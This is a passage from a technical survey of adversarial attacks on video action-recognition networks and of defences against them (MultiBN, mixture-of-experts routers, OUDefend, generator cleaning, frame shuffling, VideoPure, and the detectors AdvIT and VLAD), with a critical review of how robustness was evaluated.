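$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[L(F(X;\theta),y)+\lambda L(D(X;\theta^{d}),z_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_{\delta_i\in S_i}L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),y)+\lambda L(D(X+\delta_i;\theta^{d}),z_i)\Big)\Big]$$

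The two terms outside the sum train the classifier to classify the action in a clean clip and the selector to recognise the clip as clean. The terms inside the sum do the same for PGD and ROA clips (N = 2). Lo and Patel set λ to 0.1, so the selector's own loss has a small weight. If the selector gives the correct kind of clip a probability of 0.80, its loss is 0.22, which adds only 0.022 to the total. The selector also learns from the classifier's loss, through the weights ρ<sub>i</sub>.

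The maximum applies only to the classifier's loss. PGD and ROA search for perturbations that make the classifier mislabel the action, and the selector trains on those perturbations. Some may also mislead the selector, but the training never searches for perturbations designed to do that.

### What automation costs

The table compares the full MultiBN with the hand-picked version and with AVG, the strongest joint training method on video. All figures are white-box accuracy in per cent.

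| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | PGD | ROA | AF | SPA | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, ResNeXt-101 | MultiBN, hand-picked | 83.7 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 40.7 |
| UCF-101, ResNeXt-101 | MultiBN with selector | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| UCF-101, ResNeXt-101 | AVG | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| UCF-101, Wide ResNet-50 | MultiBN with selector | 77.4 | 46.5 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 56.7 | 37.8 |
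| UCF-101, Wide ResNet-50 | AVG | 74.5 | 43.1 | 55.6 | 3.5 | 57.2 | 3.5 |
| HMDB-51, ResNeXt-101 | MultiBN with selector | 51.1 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 7.8 | 29.9 | 5.0 |
| HMDB-51, ResNeXt-101 | AVG | 39.0 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 2.8 | 26.2 | 1.4 |

Selecting the branch automatically lowers union accuracy from 40.7% to 34.8%, which is still about twice AVG's 17.3%. Clean accuracy falls more, from 83.7% to 74.2%.

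The selector sending clean clips to the wrong branch can't by itself explain the drop in clean accuracy to 74.2%, unless its mistakes fell on unusually difficult clips. With hand-picked branches, clean videos scored at least 79.0% on every branch, including the wrong ones. Otherwise, either training with the selector made the branches themselves worse, or blends of branches work less well than any single branch. The blending formula is one possible cause. Every branch has to process every clip to compute the sum, so a branch is no longer reserved for one kind of input during training, and MultiBN may lose some of the separation it depends on.

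On CIFAR10 photographs, the full MultiBN lost almost no clean accuracy (94.2%, compared with 94.3% for an undefended network). Its union accuracy of 36.9% was the highest of the methods tested, about three points above MAX. It's hard to say why it does worse on video. The selector's output may be less decisive there, which would mean more blending of the branches.

MultiBN's lead over AVG also depends heavily on one attack. On Wide ResNet-50, MultiBN is only three or four points ahead on clean videos, PGD and ROA, and half a point behind on SPA. Its union accuracy is 37.8%, against 3.5% for AVG, almost entirely because of AF, where AVG's accuracy collapses and MultiBN keeps 48.1%. The pattern is milder on ResNeXt-101, where MultiBN leads by 26 points on AF and by four to seven points everywhere else. If a defender expected only the two attacks used in training, the case for adding branches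 and a selector would be much weaker.

On HMDB-51, the smaller and harder dataset, MultiBN again outperforms every other method. Its 5.0% union accuracy is still of little practical use, because an attacker who could choose among the four attacks would succeed on 19 out of 20 videos.

### Inputs the selector never trained on

AF and SPA are not used in training, so the selector has no class for them. Its three probabilities always add up to 1, so a clip with an unfamiliar attack gets the weights of the class it most resembles. Lo and Patel intend this, because AF should look like ROA and go to the physically realisable branch, and SPA should look like PGD and go to the Lp-bounded one.

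The accuracy figures suggest that the system mostly favours the right branch. Under AF, the Lp-bounded branch alone scored 1.9% and the clean branch 5.9%, so the full system could hardly have reached 44.3% without giving most of the weight to the physically realisable branch on many clips. Under SPA, the full system scored 53.7%, while neither of the wrong branches scored more than 26.6%. The 2020 preprint describes the detector's groupings the other way round, with AF mostly in the Lp-bounded group and SPA in the physically realisable one, but it also says this result suits the design, so the two names are probably swapped. AF accuracy is still almost 13 points lower than when the branch is picked by hand, a larger drop than for any other input, so the selector seems to be least reliable on borders.

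The design has no mechanism for attacks that fit neither group. A clip with spatial distortion in one frame, or with a colour flicker across all frames, still gets three weights that add up to 1. The selector might put most of the weight on a branch with no particular resistance to the attack. It might instead spread the weights evenly, and the network would then run on an average of the three branches' parameters, which it may seldom have done in training. An attack that combines faint noise over the whole frame with an opaque rectangle poses the same problem, since each of the two robust branches is weak against one part of it.

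Lo and Patel acknowledge in the preprint that forcing an unknown attack into a known class isn't a proper solution, and they leave open-set recognition to future work. An open-set method lets a classifier report that an input belongs to none of its classes. Such a method would flag a clip with an unknown attack, but MultiBN would still need to label the clip and has no fourth branch to use.

### Attacking the selector

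Lo and Patel assume that the attacker knows both the selector and the branches, so their ordinary attacks already account for the selector. Because the blending is smooth, PGD can compute gradients through both. The ordinary gradient therefore includes the effect of any small pixel change that would harm the prediction by shifting weight to a worse branch.

They also built an adaptive attack that goes after the selector directly, by adding its loss to the classifier's:

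$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\left[L(F(X+\delta;\theta),y)+\lambda L(D(X+\delta;\theta^{d}),z)\right]$$

where z is the true kind of input. With a positive λ, the attack tries to make the classifier name the wrong action and the selector name the wrong kind of input at the same time. It turned out to be weaker than the ordinary attack. Accuracy rose under all four attack types as λ moved further from zero, and Lo and Patel conclude that the adaptive attack fails to break MultiBN.

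The result is not very surprising, because PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient. Suppose that, at some pixel, the classifier's loss has a gradient of +2 and the selector's a gradient of −3. With λ = 1, the sum is −1, so PGD darkens the pixel, which lowers the classifier's loss. If this happens at many pixels and the selector still recognises the attack, the attacker has done less damage to the classifier without fooling the selector.

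An attack that fools the selector may do so too late to fool the newly selected branch. While the selector still gives most of the weight to the correct branch, the attack computes its gradients mainly through that branch, and perturbations usually transfer poorly between branches. If the selector switched after the third of the attack's five steps, only two steps would remain to attack the new branch.

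A confident selector also hides the gradient that the attack needs. Without noise, the sensitivity of a branch's weight to the selector's score for it is

$$\frac{\partial \rho_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\rho_i(1-\rho_i)}{\tau}$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the score before the selector turns it into a probability. In the example above, at a temperature of 1, the clean branch has a sensitivity of 0.16. If its weight were 0.9999, the sensitivity would be 0.0001. The ordinary attack would then have almost no information about how to change the branch, even if a modest perturbation could change it. The added loss suffers from the same problem, because its gradient with respect to the correct kind's score is proportional to one minus that kind's probability.

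An attacker could avoid this by picking a weak branch k and steering the clip towards it:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\left[L(F(X+\delta;\theta),y)-\lambda L(D(X+\delta;\theta^{d}),z_k)\right]$$

The minus sign rewards perturbations that make the selector more certain of branch k. This term's gradient is nearly at full strength when the selector gives k almost no probability, which is where the other two attacks have the least signal. The attacker could spend the early steps on the selector alone and start on the classifier once the clip had reached branch k. Lo and Patel's adaptive attack instead pushes the clip away from the correct kind without targeting a particular branch, and it attacks the selector and classifier together from the start, so its failure doesn't rule out a staged attack with a chosen target.

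An attacker who steers a clip to the wrong branch could sharply reduce accuracy. In the branch matrix, accuracy on ROA clips is 65.6% on the physically realisable branch and 7.7% on the Lp-bounded one. For AF, the figures are 57.0% and 1.9%. An attacker would gain less by steering PGD clips, since accuracy on them is 46.4% on the right branch and 21.3% on the weakest.

These figures come from the version with hand-picked branches, where the attack could target the classifier alone, so they don't measure how the full system would perform. A steered ROA attack would also have to use its rectangle to make the selector classify the attack as faint noise. This may be feasible, because a 30 × 30 rectangle in each of 40 frames gives the attacker 108,000 colour values to set almost freely, and rectangles of that size defeat an undefended network almost completely. The selector may be harder to fool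 than an undefended network, since it has had some training on attacked clips. Until someone runs the steered attack, 34.8% is best read as an upper limit on MultiBN's union accuracy.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

Kinfu and Vidal object more broadly that the experiments on MultiBN cover only weak attacks and that its accuracy under stronger ones is unknown. They cite the 2020 preprint, so they don't account for everything in the final version.

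It is also only partly right about PGD. At Lo and Patel's budget of 4, Kinfu and Vidal's rule gives a best step size of 1.0, which is the step size the preprint lists. Both papers' attacks also reduce an undefended ResNeXt-101 to roughly 3% accuracy.

The number of steps is a better target for criticism. With a budget of 4 and steps of 1, a pixel needs four of the five steps to reach the limit. If its gradient changes sign for one step, it ends at 3. This hardly matters against an undefended network, which fails anyway, but five steps leave little room to search for the less obvious perturbations that might defeat a network trained to resist attacks. Placing the rectangles at random also makes ROA weaker than it could be.

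The sanity checks in Lo and Patel's paper answer some of this. They varied the number of steps and the budget for all four attack types, and MultiBN stayed ahead of both AVG and the undefended network throughout. They also compared white-box with black-box attacks. If a defence merely hides its gradients, perturbations computed on another network can do more damage than those computed on the defended one. Here they did much less:

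| Attack | White-box accuracy (%) | Black-box accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.6 | 73.6 |
| ROA | 58.6 | 74.0 |
| AF | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| SPA | 53.7 | 71.5 |

Under black-box attack, MultiBN's union accuracy was 63.5%, the highest of the five methods tested and about six points above MAX. These results make severe gradient masking unlikely, but the black-box attack was weak. It used a substitute network trained only on clean videos, and none of the four attack types lowered MultiBN's accuracy by as much as three points from its clean 74.2%. White-box attacks could lower accuracy more than this and still miss much stronger perturbations. A substitute trained on PGD and ROA would have made the test more demanding.

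The checks on attack steps and budgets show that MultiBN does better than AVG under the same attacks, but not whether those attacks are suitable for testing a model with a selector. If an attack lacks information about how to change the branch, running it for more steps may not provide that information.

### Routing attacks on video mixtures of experts

The most direct evidence on that question comes from another kind of model, the mixture of experts, which contains several networks, called experts, and a small router that decides which of them should process a given input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on the router in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*. Their main experiments used UCF-101 and four 3D ResNet-18 experts, with a router that picks one expert per clip.

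The router has much the same role as MultiBN's selector, but each expert is a complete network rather than a set of normalisation parameters, and the router doesn't try to recognise attack types. All the attacks are faint noise bounded in the L-infinity norm.

Wang and colleagues' router attack pushes the router away from the expert selected for the clean clip and towards the lowest-scoring one, on the guess that this expert will handle the clip worst. It extends PGD with a loss term that rewards a large change in the router's output relative to the size of the perturbation, and with a separate step size for each frame, which is smaller where gradients have been large. The joint attack adds the router's loss to the loss of the whole model, so the noise is optimised to both misroute and misclassify the clip.

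These attacks used a budget of 8/255 and targeted a model that was adversarially trained in the ordinary way and had a clean accuracy of just under 50%.

| Attack | Aimed at | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Router | 42.2 |
| Refined attack, no chosen expert | Router | 23.5 |
| Refined attack, steered to the lowest-rated expert | Router | 18.1 |
| PGD | Whole model | 22.1 |
| Refined attack | Whole model | 15.1 |
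| Joint attack, no chosen expert | Both | 7.0 |
| Joint attack, steered to the lowest-rated expert | Both | 5.0 |

Plain PGD on the router has little effect, but the steered router attack does more damage than PGD on the whole model, even though its loss does not use the action label. A failed attack on a router is therefore poor evidence that the router is safe, and Lo and Patel base their conclusion on one such failure.

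Adding the router's loss to the model's loss, which is essentially Lo and Patel's adaptive attack, lowers accuracy here from 15.1% to 7.0%, whereas it weakened the attack on MultiBN. This may be because the router makes a hard choice of a single expert. An attack on the whole model gets little information about how to change that choice, so the router's loss adds useful information. MultiBN blends its branches, which already gives the ordinary attack some of that information, at least while the selector has low confidence. As the selector's confidence increases, it behaves more like the router. Steering adds a further gain of only two to five points in both comparisons.

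Wang and colleagues' defence, joint adversarial training, has three stages in each epoch:

1. The router trains against attacks on its choice, so that it keeps choosing the same expert.
2. The router attack identifies the two experts that attacked clips are most likely to reach, and these train against attacks on themselves.
3. The whole model trains against attacks on its final output.

All three stages also penalise large changes in output relative to the perturbation. The next table compares this method, in per cent, with other ways of training the same kind of model, again at 8/255. The results for ordinary training come from a separate evaluation, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table.

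| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Router attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 6.2 |
| Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive method | 49.7 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Stage 3 only | 51.7 | 30.2 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 9.8 |
| All three stages | 54.3 | 36.4 | 34.3 | 51.9 | 34.0 |

The adaptive method's results are the most worrying for anyone testing a model with a router. The model scores slightly higher than the ordinarily trained one under AutoAttack but labels nothing correctly under the joint attack. Training the whole model against refined attacks helps with PGD but leaves accuracy under the joint attack below 10%. Accuracy improves greatly only when the router and the weak experts also get their own training.

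Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the defence trains on attacks similar to those in the test. The router attack result also calls for some caution, because the fully trained model keeps about 52% accuracy at every budget from 8/255 to 14/255. Either its router has become very stable or the attack can no longer find a useful gradient. A router that sent every clip to the same expert would also pass this test, but it would leave the other three experts unused. The AutoAttack result is more reassuring, since one of AutoAttack's component attacks uses no gradients and the model's 34.3% accuracy under AutoAttack is close to its 34.0% under the joint attack.

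These experiments include no rectangle or border attacks, and no expert specialises in one attack type. In MultiBN the branches differ by design, so misrouting a clip might reduce accuracy more than it does here. The remedy could be applied to MultiBN with fairly little extra computation, by including in its loss clips that PGD and ROA have altered specifically to make the selector choose the wrong branch. Finding these clips would take extra attack steps, but only through the lightweight selector, not the main network.

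## Removing or detecting the perturbation

The defences so far train the network to label a clip correctly despite the perturbation. A defender can instead try to remove the perturbation, or at least detect it. Some of these methods work in front of any classifier, so the classifier doesn't need retraining for each new attack type. But they are easy to overrate without testing them against an adaptive attack.

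### A restoration block inside the network

*Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (Lo, Valanarasu and Patel, 2020) introduces OUDefend, which cleans the network's activations rather than the clip. OUDefend is a small block placed late in a 3D ResNet-18, after the conv4 layers. It takes in feature maps and outputs corrected maps of the same shape.

Two branches process the maps. The undercomplete branch shrinks and then enlarges them, as most image restoration networks do, and the overcomplete branch does the reverse. On a map of half the original width, a filter three positions wide covers six of the original positions, so it responds to context. On a map of twice the original width, it covers only one and a half, so it responds to fine detail. The block merges the two results and adds them to the original maps, so it only has to learn a correction.

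The block learns together with the rest of the network through ordinary adversarial training, with no separate loss to make it produce clean feature maps. The table shows accuracy on UCF-101 in per cent.

| Test | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with OUDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 2.56 | 33.94 | 34.18 |
| PGD, L2 | 3.25 | 35.05 | 35.32 |
| MultAV | 7.19 | 47.00 | 47.63 |
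| ROA | 0.16 | 41.29 | 42.00 |
| AF | 0.24 | 74.81 | 81.76 |
| SPA | 4.39 | 55.99 | 56.25 |

OUDefend improves every row, but five of the six gains are below one point and could easily be chance. The seven-point gain on AF accounts for about three quarters of the average gain. Each figure in the last two columns comes from a different network, trained on the attack in that row, so the table shows that the design works with several attack types but doesn't show that one network can resist them all.

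Clean accuracy also rises with the block, from 76.9% to 77.9%. Both networks trained only on clean videos, so the comparison doesn't measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

Lo and colleagues' feature maps help explain the AF result. In the OUDefend network trained on AF, activations near the border are almost zero, which supports the earlier suspicion that AF training mainly teaches a network to ignore the edge of the frame. Adding a denoising block designed for still images lowered average accuracy over the six attacks to 42.2%, from 48.0% with plain adversarial training.

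The block is part of the network, so the attacks compute their gradients through it. Its results therefore don't depend on the attacker being unaware of the block, which may be why they are so modest.

### A generator in front of the classifier

Kinfu and Vidal clean the clip itself. Their 3D APE-GAN is a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks with opposed goals. A generator G receives an attacked clip and outputs a reconstruction. A discriminator D receives either an original clip or a reconstruction and estimates which it is. They train on

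$$\min_{\theta_G}\max_{\theta_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_1\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(G(X+\delta),X\big)+\gamma_2\big(\log D(X)-\log D(G(X+\delta))\big)\right]$$

The first term measures the average squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. Alone, it tends to produce blurry results, because blurring keeps the squared error low when the detail is uncertain. The second term penalises reconstructions that the discriminator can tell from real clips. The weights γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> balance the two terms.

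The simpler version passes the reconstruction to an ordinary classifier with no adversarial training. Generative adversarial training (GAT) instead trains the generator and the classifier together and adds the classification loss. The next table compares both versions with curriculum training, Kinfu and Vidal's best method without a generator, under full-frame PGD on UCF-101. Budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale and accuracy is in per cent.

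| Defence | Clean | Budget 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum training | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| 3D APE-GAN, ordinary classifier | 81.6 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| GAT | 81.1 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 56.6 | 51.3 |

The generator appears to triple accuracy at the largest budget, but Kinfu and Vidal use it as a preprocessing step, "and thus it is not being attacked". The attacker had all the weights of the curriculum-trained system but only the classifier's weights in the other two, so the rows don't measure the same thing. Leaving the generator out of the attack is a little strange, since their training objective already defines an attack through the generator and classifier together, which they could have used for testing.

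They also trained both versions on a mix of attack types with adaptive sampling, and tested them on the same 100 videos as the version without a generator.

| Test | Adaptive sampling alone | With 3D APE-GAN | With GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.6 | 92.7 | 79.3 |
| Frame saliency, single step | 74.4 | 74.0 | 85.1 |
| Frame saliency, iterative | 74.9 | 76.6 | 86.3 |
| Masked PGD | 67.5 | 63.1 | 81.9 |
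| Border | 80.2 | 63.4 | 86.6 |

The generator brings no clear benefit when paired with an ordinary classifier, and on borders it is 17 points worse than adaptive sampling alone. GAT looks much better, but its accuracy is higher under all four attacks than on clean videos. For example, it is 85.1% under the single-step saliency attack and 79.3% on clean videos. An attacker could lower accuracy more by leaving the clips unchanged, so 85.1% can't be the worst case. Several results in the VFAT-WS paper by Wang and colleagues show the same pattern.

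Attacks that weren't computed through the generator would explain accuracy close to the clean level, but not above it. The excess may come from GAT's training objective, which contains only attacked clips, so the generator may damage clean clips by "removing" noise that isn't there. Label leaking could also explain it. The attacker computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can contain a hint of that label, and a network trained on many such perturbations may learn to use the hint. With only 100 videos, chance could also account for a few points, though probably not for a gap in the same direction in all four rows. Testing GAT with attacks computed through the generator would show how much of its advantage is real.

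### Shuffling the frames

Temporal shuffling needs no training. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) based the defence in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* on the observation that action classifiers use motion less than one would expect. They took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four models all labelled correctly and replaced every frame in each video with a copy of a single frame from that video. The models still labelled 62% to 69% of these motionless clips correctly, presumably from objects and backgrounds.

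Perturbations are much more sensitive to order. PGD tunes the noise in each frame to that frame's position in the clip, and the noise largely stops working when the frame moves elsewhere. The defence exploits this difference:

1. For each position in the new clip, it picks a random frame from up to h<sub>1</sub> places earlier or later, but never the frame already there.
2. It copies that frame and those after it, h<sub>2</sub> frames in all, to keep some of the local motion.
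3. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and combines the classifier's outputs.

With h<sub>1</sub> = 4 and h<sub>2</sub> = 3, for example, frames 14 to 16 might fill positions 10 to 12. This defense raised I3D's accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 4/255 from 0.3% to 94.1%, while accuracy on clean videos stayed at 97.7%. It also restored accuracy under a one-frame attack to 97.7%. X3D was harder to protect, reaching only 37.6% accuracy under the iterative attack. Hwang and colleagues found that a perturbation made to fool X3D at one frame also works on nearby frames.

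Hwang and colleagues also tried expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, here many shuffles, so that the perturbation works on most of them. The defended I3D kept 97.6% accuracy under EOT. They suggest that there are too many possible orders for EOT to cover. But their EOT attack was weaker than the ordinary one even on the undefended I3D, where it left 5.5% accuracy instead of 0.3%, so the defended model's high accuracy may be partly due to how they implemented EOT.

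A later test strongly suggests that it was. In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked shuffling on 101 UCF-101 videos with a non-local network (NL), a 3D convolutional network with an added attention-like operation. Accuracy was 84.1% under PGD computed on the classifier alone, 12.9% when the attack took the shuffling into account, and 5.9% under EOT. The most direct comparison is on SlowFast, another 3D convolutional network, with Kinetics-400 videos and a budget of 4/255. Hwang and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy under EOT, but Jiang and colleagues measured 3.0%.

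An attacker may not need to know about the shuffling to defeat it. The temporal translation attack (TT) combines gradients from several time-altered versions of a clip, so its noise depends less on exact frame positions. Noise computed on the NL classifier alone lowered accuracy to 12.9% with shuffling, about the same as with no defence (11.8%).

### VideoPure

One cleaning method, purification, uses a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images or videos in many small denoising steps. DiffPure, a defence for still images, adds enough random noise to an attacked picture to mask the perturbation, then runs the model to remove both. The result should look like the original picture because the model has learned what clean pictures look like.

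Jiang and colleagues' VideoPure adapts this idea to video using ModelScope, a publicly available text-to-video model. An encoder first compresses a clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels into a latent, an array with 1/48 as many numbers. The rest of the process has three parts.

**Inversion.** Instead of adding random noise, VideoPure runs the denoising process backwards for six steps. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise ε in the latent z, and the method uses the prediction to make the latent noisier:

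$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{z_{t-1}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon^*}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon^*$$

The fraction estimates the clean latent, and the other terms mix it with slightly more noise. The fixed number ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls as t rises, so each step keeps less of the clip. Ordinary inversion reconstructs the input so closely that it also restores the perturbation. VideoPure therefore uses the noise predicted for the first frame, ε*, in every frame, which keeps the clip's broad structure but loses the fine detail. This change alone raised accuracy under PGD from 36.6% to 94.1%.

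**Spatial-temporal optimisation.** The model then denoises the latent in six steps, each producing an estimate of the clean clip. VideoPure adjusts every estimate to lower two losses. The spatial loss falls as the estimate moves away from the latent of the input, on the assumption that the input contains the perturbation. The temporal loss falls as neighbouring frames become more similar, after an optical flow model has accounted for motion between them.

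**Voting.** Six steps give seven candidates, counting the final result. The classifier labels each one, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The whole procedure takes 8.5 seconds per clip on a consumer graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for a video version of DiffPure.

The next table gives accuracy on UCF-101 with the NL model, in per cent. The tests used only videos that the classifier labelled correctly without an attack or a defence.

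| Attack | Attacker knows the defence | Shuffling | DiffPure | VideoPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| PGD | No | 84.1 | 88.2 | 94.1 |
| TT | No | 12.9 | 72.3 | 55.4 |
| PGD with BPDA | Yes | 12.9 | 72.3 | 100 |
| TT with BPDA | Yes | 9.9 | 62.4 | 80.2 |
| EOT with BPDA | Yes | 5.9 | 39.6 | 97.0 |
| PGD with DiffAttack | Yes | – | 65.4 | 89.1 |

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack defences whose gradient is hard to compute. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as though the defence had returned its input unchanged. DiffAttack instead computes the gradient through the steps of a diffusion-based defence.

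### Why 100% is a bad sign

Accuracy under PGD rises from 94.1% to 100% when the attacker knows about VideoPure. The increase can't be real robustness, because the attacker can always ignore that knowledge and submit the clips from the first attack. The 100% is even higher than the clean accuracy of 96%, so the informed attack helps the classifier. The likely explanation is gradient masking.

VideoPure's spatial loss may produce this effect quite directly. Suppose the latent of an attacked clip is s + n, where s is the scene and n the perturbation, and that denoising removes n completely. The spatial loss then pushes the result further away from the input, by some fraction c of the distance between them:

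$$s + c\,\big(s-(s+n)\big) = s - c\,n$$

The output contains the perturbation with its sign reversed. BPDA computes its gradients as if the output contained +n, so each step meant to raise the loss would lower it. This explanation is simplified, and Jiang and colleagues don't offer it, but it would account for accuracy above the clean level.

The ablation by Jiang and colleagues is consistent with the spatial loss working by obscuring gradients. With inversion and voting alone, accuracy was 95.1% under plain PGD and 69.3% under PGD with BPDA. Adding the spatial loss changed these to 94.1% and 100%. If this loss removed more of the perturbation, it should also have helped against plain PGD. Jiang and colleagues say the loss is partly meant to make gradients hard for an attacker to estimate.

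Results at larger perturbation budgets give the same impression. As the limit rises from 4/255 to 16/255, accuracy under plain PGD falls from 94.1% to 73.3%, but under PGD with BPDA it stays at 100%. At 16/255, a black-box version of TT, computed on a different classifier with no knowledge of the defence, reduced accuracy to an average of 50.8% across the two classifiers and two datasets.

Some evidence does favor VideoPure, which kept 97.0% accuracy under EOT and 89.1% under DiffAttack. The EOT result is weak evidence because, as Jiang and colleagues themselves point out, VideoPure uses no random numbers, so EOT has nothing to average. The EOT attack also uses BPDA's approximation, so it may have the same sign error.

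DiffAttack provides better evidence than BPDA because *VideoPure* describes its gradients as more accurate. With SlowFast on UCF-101, DiffAttack lowered accuracy to 63.4%, compared with 90.1% for BPDA, so better gradients found perturbations that BPDA had missed. However, *VideoPure* doesn't say how its version of DiffAttack handles the optimisation or the vote.

Computing a gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) puts the memory needed at up to 25 gigabytes for five steps on one 256 × 256 image. The original *DiffAttack* (2023) saves memory by processing the steps in segments and recomputing what it needs, but this takes longer.

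On still images, improved attacks have repeatedly lowered the reported robustness of diffusion purifiers. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR10 at 81.5% or 46.8%, depending on the gradient-based attack. They approximated the gradients of the full denoising process by using a shorter one. They also found that PGD with EOT lowered the accuracy of diffusion purifiers more than AutoAttack did. VideoPure's 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, measured on 30 videos, may therefore overstate its robustness.

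*ADBM* (2024) found even these tests insufficient. The shorter process doesn't give the full gradient, and an earlier attack that did compute it used too few steps or too few random samples. That attack used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, so an attacker can compute exact gradients, but it takes longer.

These exact-gradient studies cover still images. VideoPure would be harder to attack this way because its optimisation already uses a gradient, so an exact attack would need the derivative of that gradient. The vote has no useful gradient, but an attacker could average the loss over the seven candidates instead. This attack would take a lot of computation, but it could settle whether VideoPure's robustness is real.

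The most damaging attack on each model is a better guide to robustness than the average over all attacks, which Jiang and colleagues emphasise. On average, accuracy is 82.3% with VideoPure and 70.6% with DiffPure. Under the worst of the six attacks for each combination of classifier and dataset, it is between 55% and 66% with VideoPure and between 40% and 54% with DiffPure. VideoPure still does better, but even these worst-case figures are upper limits on each defence's robustness.

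### Faint noise and opaque patches

Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure only against noise bounded in the L-infinity or L2 norm, not against rectangles, borders or flickering. Hwang and colleagues tested their shuffling defence against flickering, but not against patches.

Good results on faint noise are unlikely to carry over to an opaque patch. Under a budget of 4/255, a pixel with a value of 120 stays between 116 and 124, so the purifier only has to remove a small error. A patch can replace the 120 with anything from 0 to 255, and the original value is lost. The purifier would then have to find the patch, distinguish it from the real scene, and generate a replacement for what it covers. Other frames may show the missing part, but only if the patch moves relative to the background.

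Added noise also does little to hide a patch. A purifier might add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about 13 times the 4/255 limit and enough to swamp a faint perturbation. But averaged over a block of 10 × 10 pixels, the noise's standard deviation falls to 0.02, so a patch made of coarse black and white blocks would remain visible. Enough noise to hide the blocks would also hide much of the action. The diffusion model isn't particularly likely to remove them either, because real videos are full of posters, logos and patterned clothes.

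In Kinfu and Vidal's results, video compression, which also discards fine detail, helped much more against some attacks than others. Compression raised accuracy from zero to about 50% under the frame saliency attacks, but left it at 7.0% under masked PGD and raised it only to 10.0% under the border attack.

### Detecting an attack

A detector doesn't have to restore the clip. It only has to notice that something is wrong, which should be easier.

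AdvIT uses the fact that neighbouring frames of a real video show nearly the same scene. It estimates the optical flow from an earlier frame to the current one and moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly, which gives a predicted version of the current frame. The scene survives this, but a perturbation usually doesn't. For action recognition, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, run the classifier on the real and the predicted frames and compare the two sets of class probabilities, P and P̂:

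$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. A large sum therefore suggests an attack.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked clips it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean clips it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random attacked clip gets a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

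AdvIT's AUC was between 0.97 and 1 on attacked frames in three other video tasks: labelling every pixel, finding objects and estimating human poses. Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed almost the same against an attacker who knew about AdvIT and tried to fool the classifier on the real and predicted frames together. But that attack perturbs only the current frame, and AdvIT predicts that frame from earlier ones. An attacker who controls the whole video could perturb those too. A sticker on a moving object would probably get past AdvIT without any special effort, because the optical flow would carry it from frame to frame along with the object.

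*Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) introduces VLAD, a detector that compares the classifier's output with that of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP scores how well each of 32 frames matches the name of each action class, and VLAD averages these scores over the frames and turns them into probabilities. The detection score is the average of the two KL divergences between these probabilities and the classifier's. It is high if, for example, the classifier's label is "playing the violin" and CLIP finds "high jump" the best match. VLAD flags videos that score above a threshold, which is a chosen percentile of the scores on clean videos. The 95th percentile would give a false positive rate of about 5%.

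The table shows AUC on Kinetics-400, averaged over four classifiers. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned shuffling into a detector by comparing the classifier's output before and after the shuffle.

| Attack | AdvIT | Shuffling | VLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on all frames | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Single-step attack on all frames | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| One-frame attack | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

With the flickering attack included, the average AUC is 0.552 for AdvIT, 0.645 for shuffling and 0.911 for VLAD. AdvIT does well only against PGD, probably because PGD makes the classifier very confident in a wrong label, with an average probability above 0.9. The other attacks leave the classifier less certain, so its outputs on the real and predicted frames differ less. VLAD had the same problem until Mumcu and Yilmaz replaced the classifier's probabilities with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all others,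 which raised VLAD's average AUC from 0.736 to 0.911.

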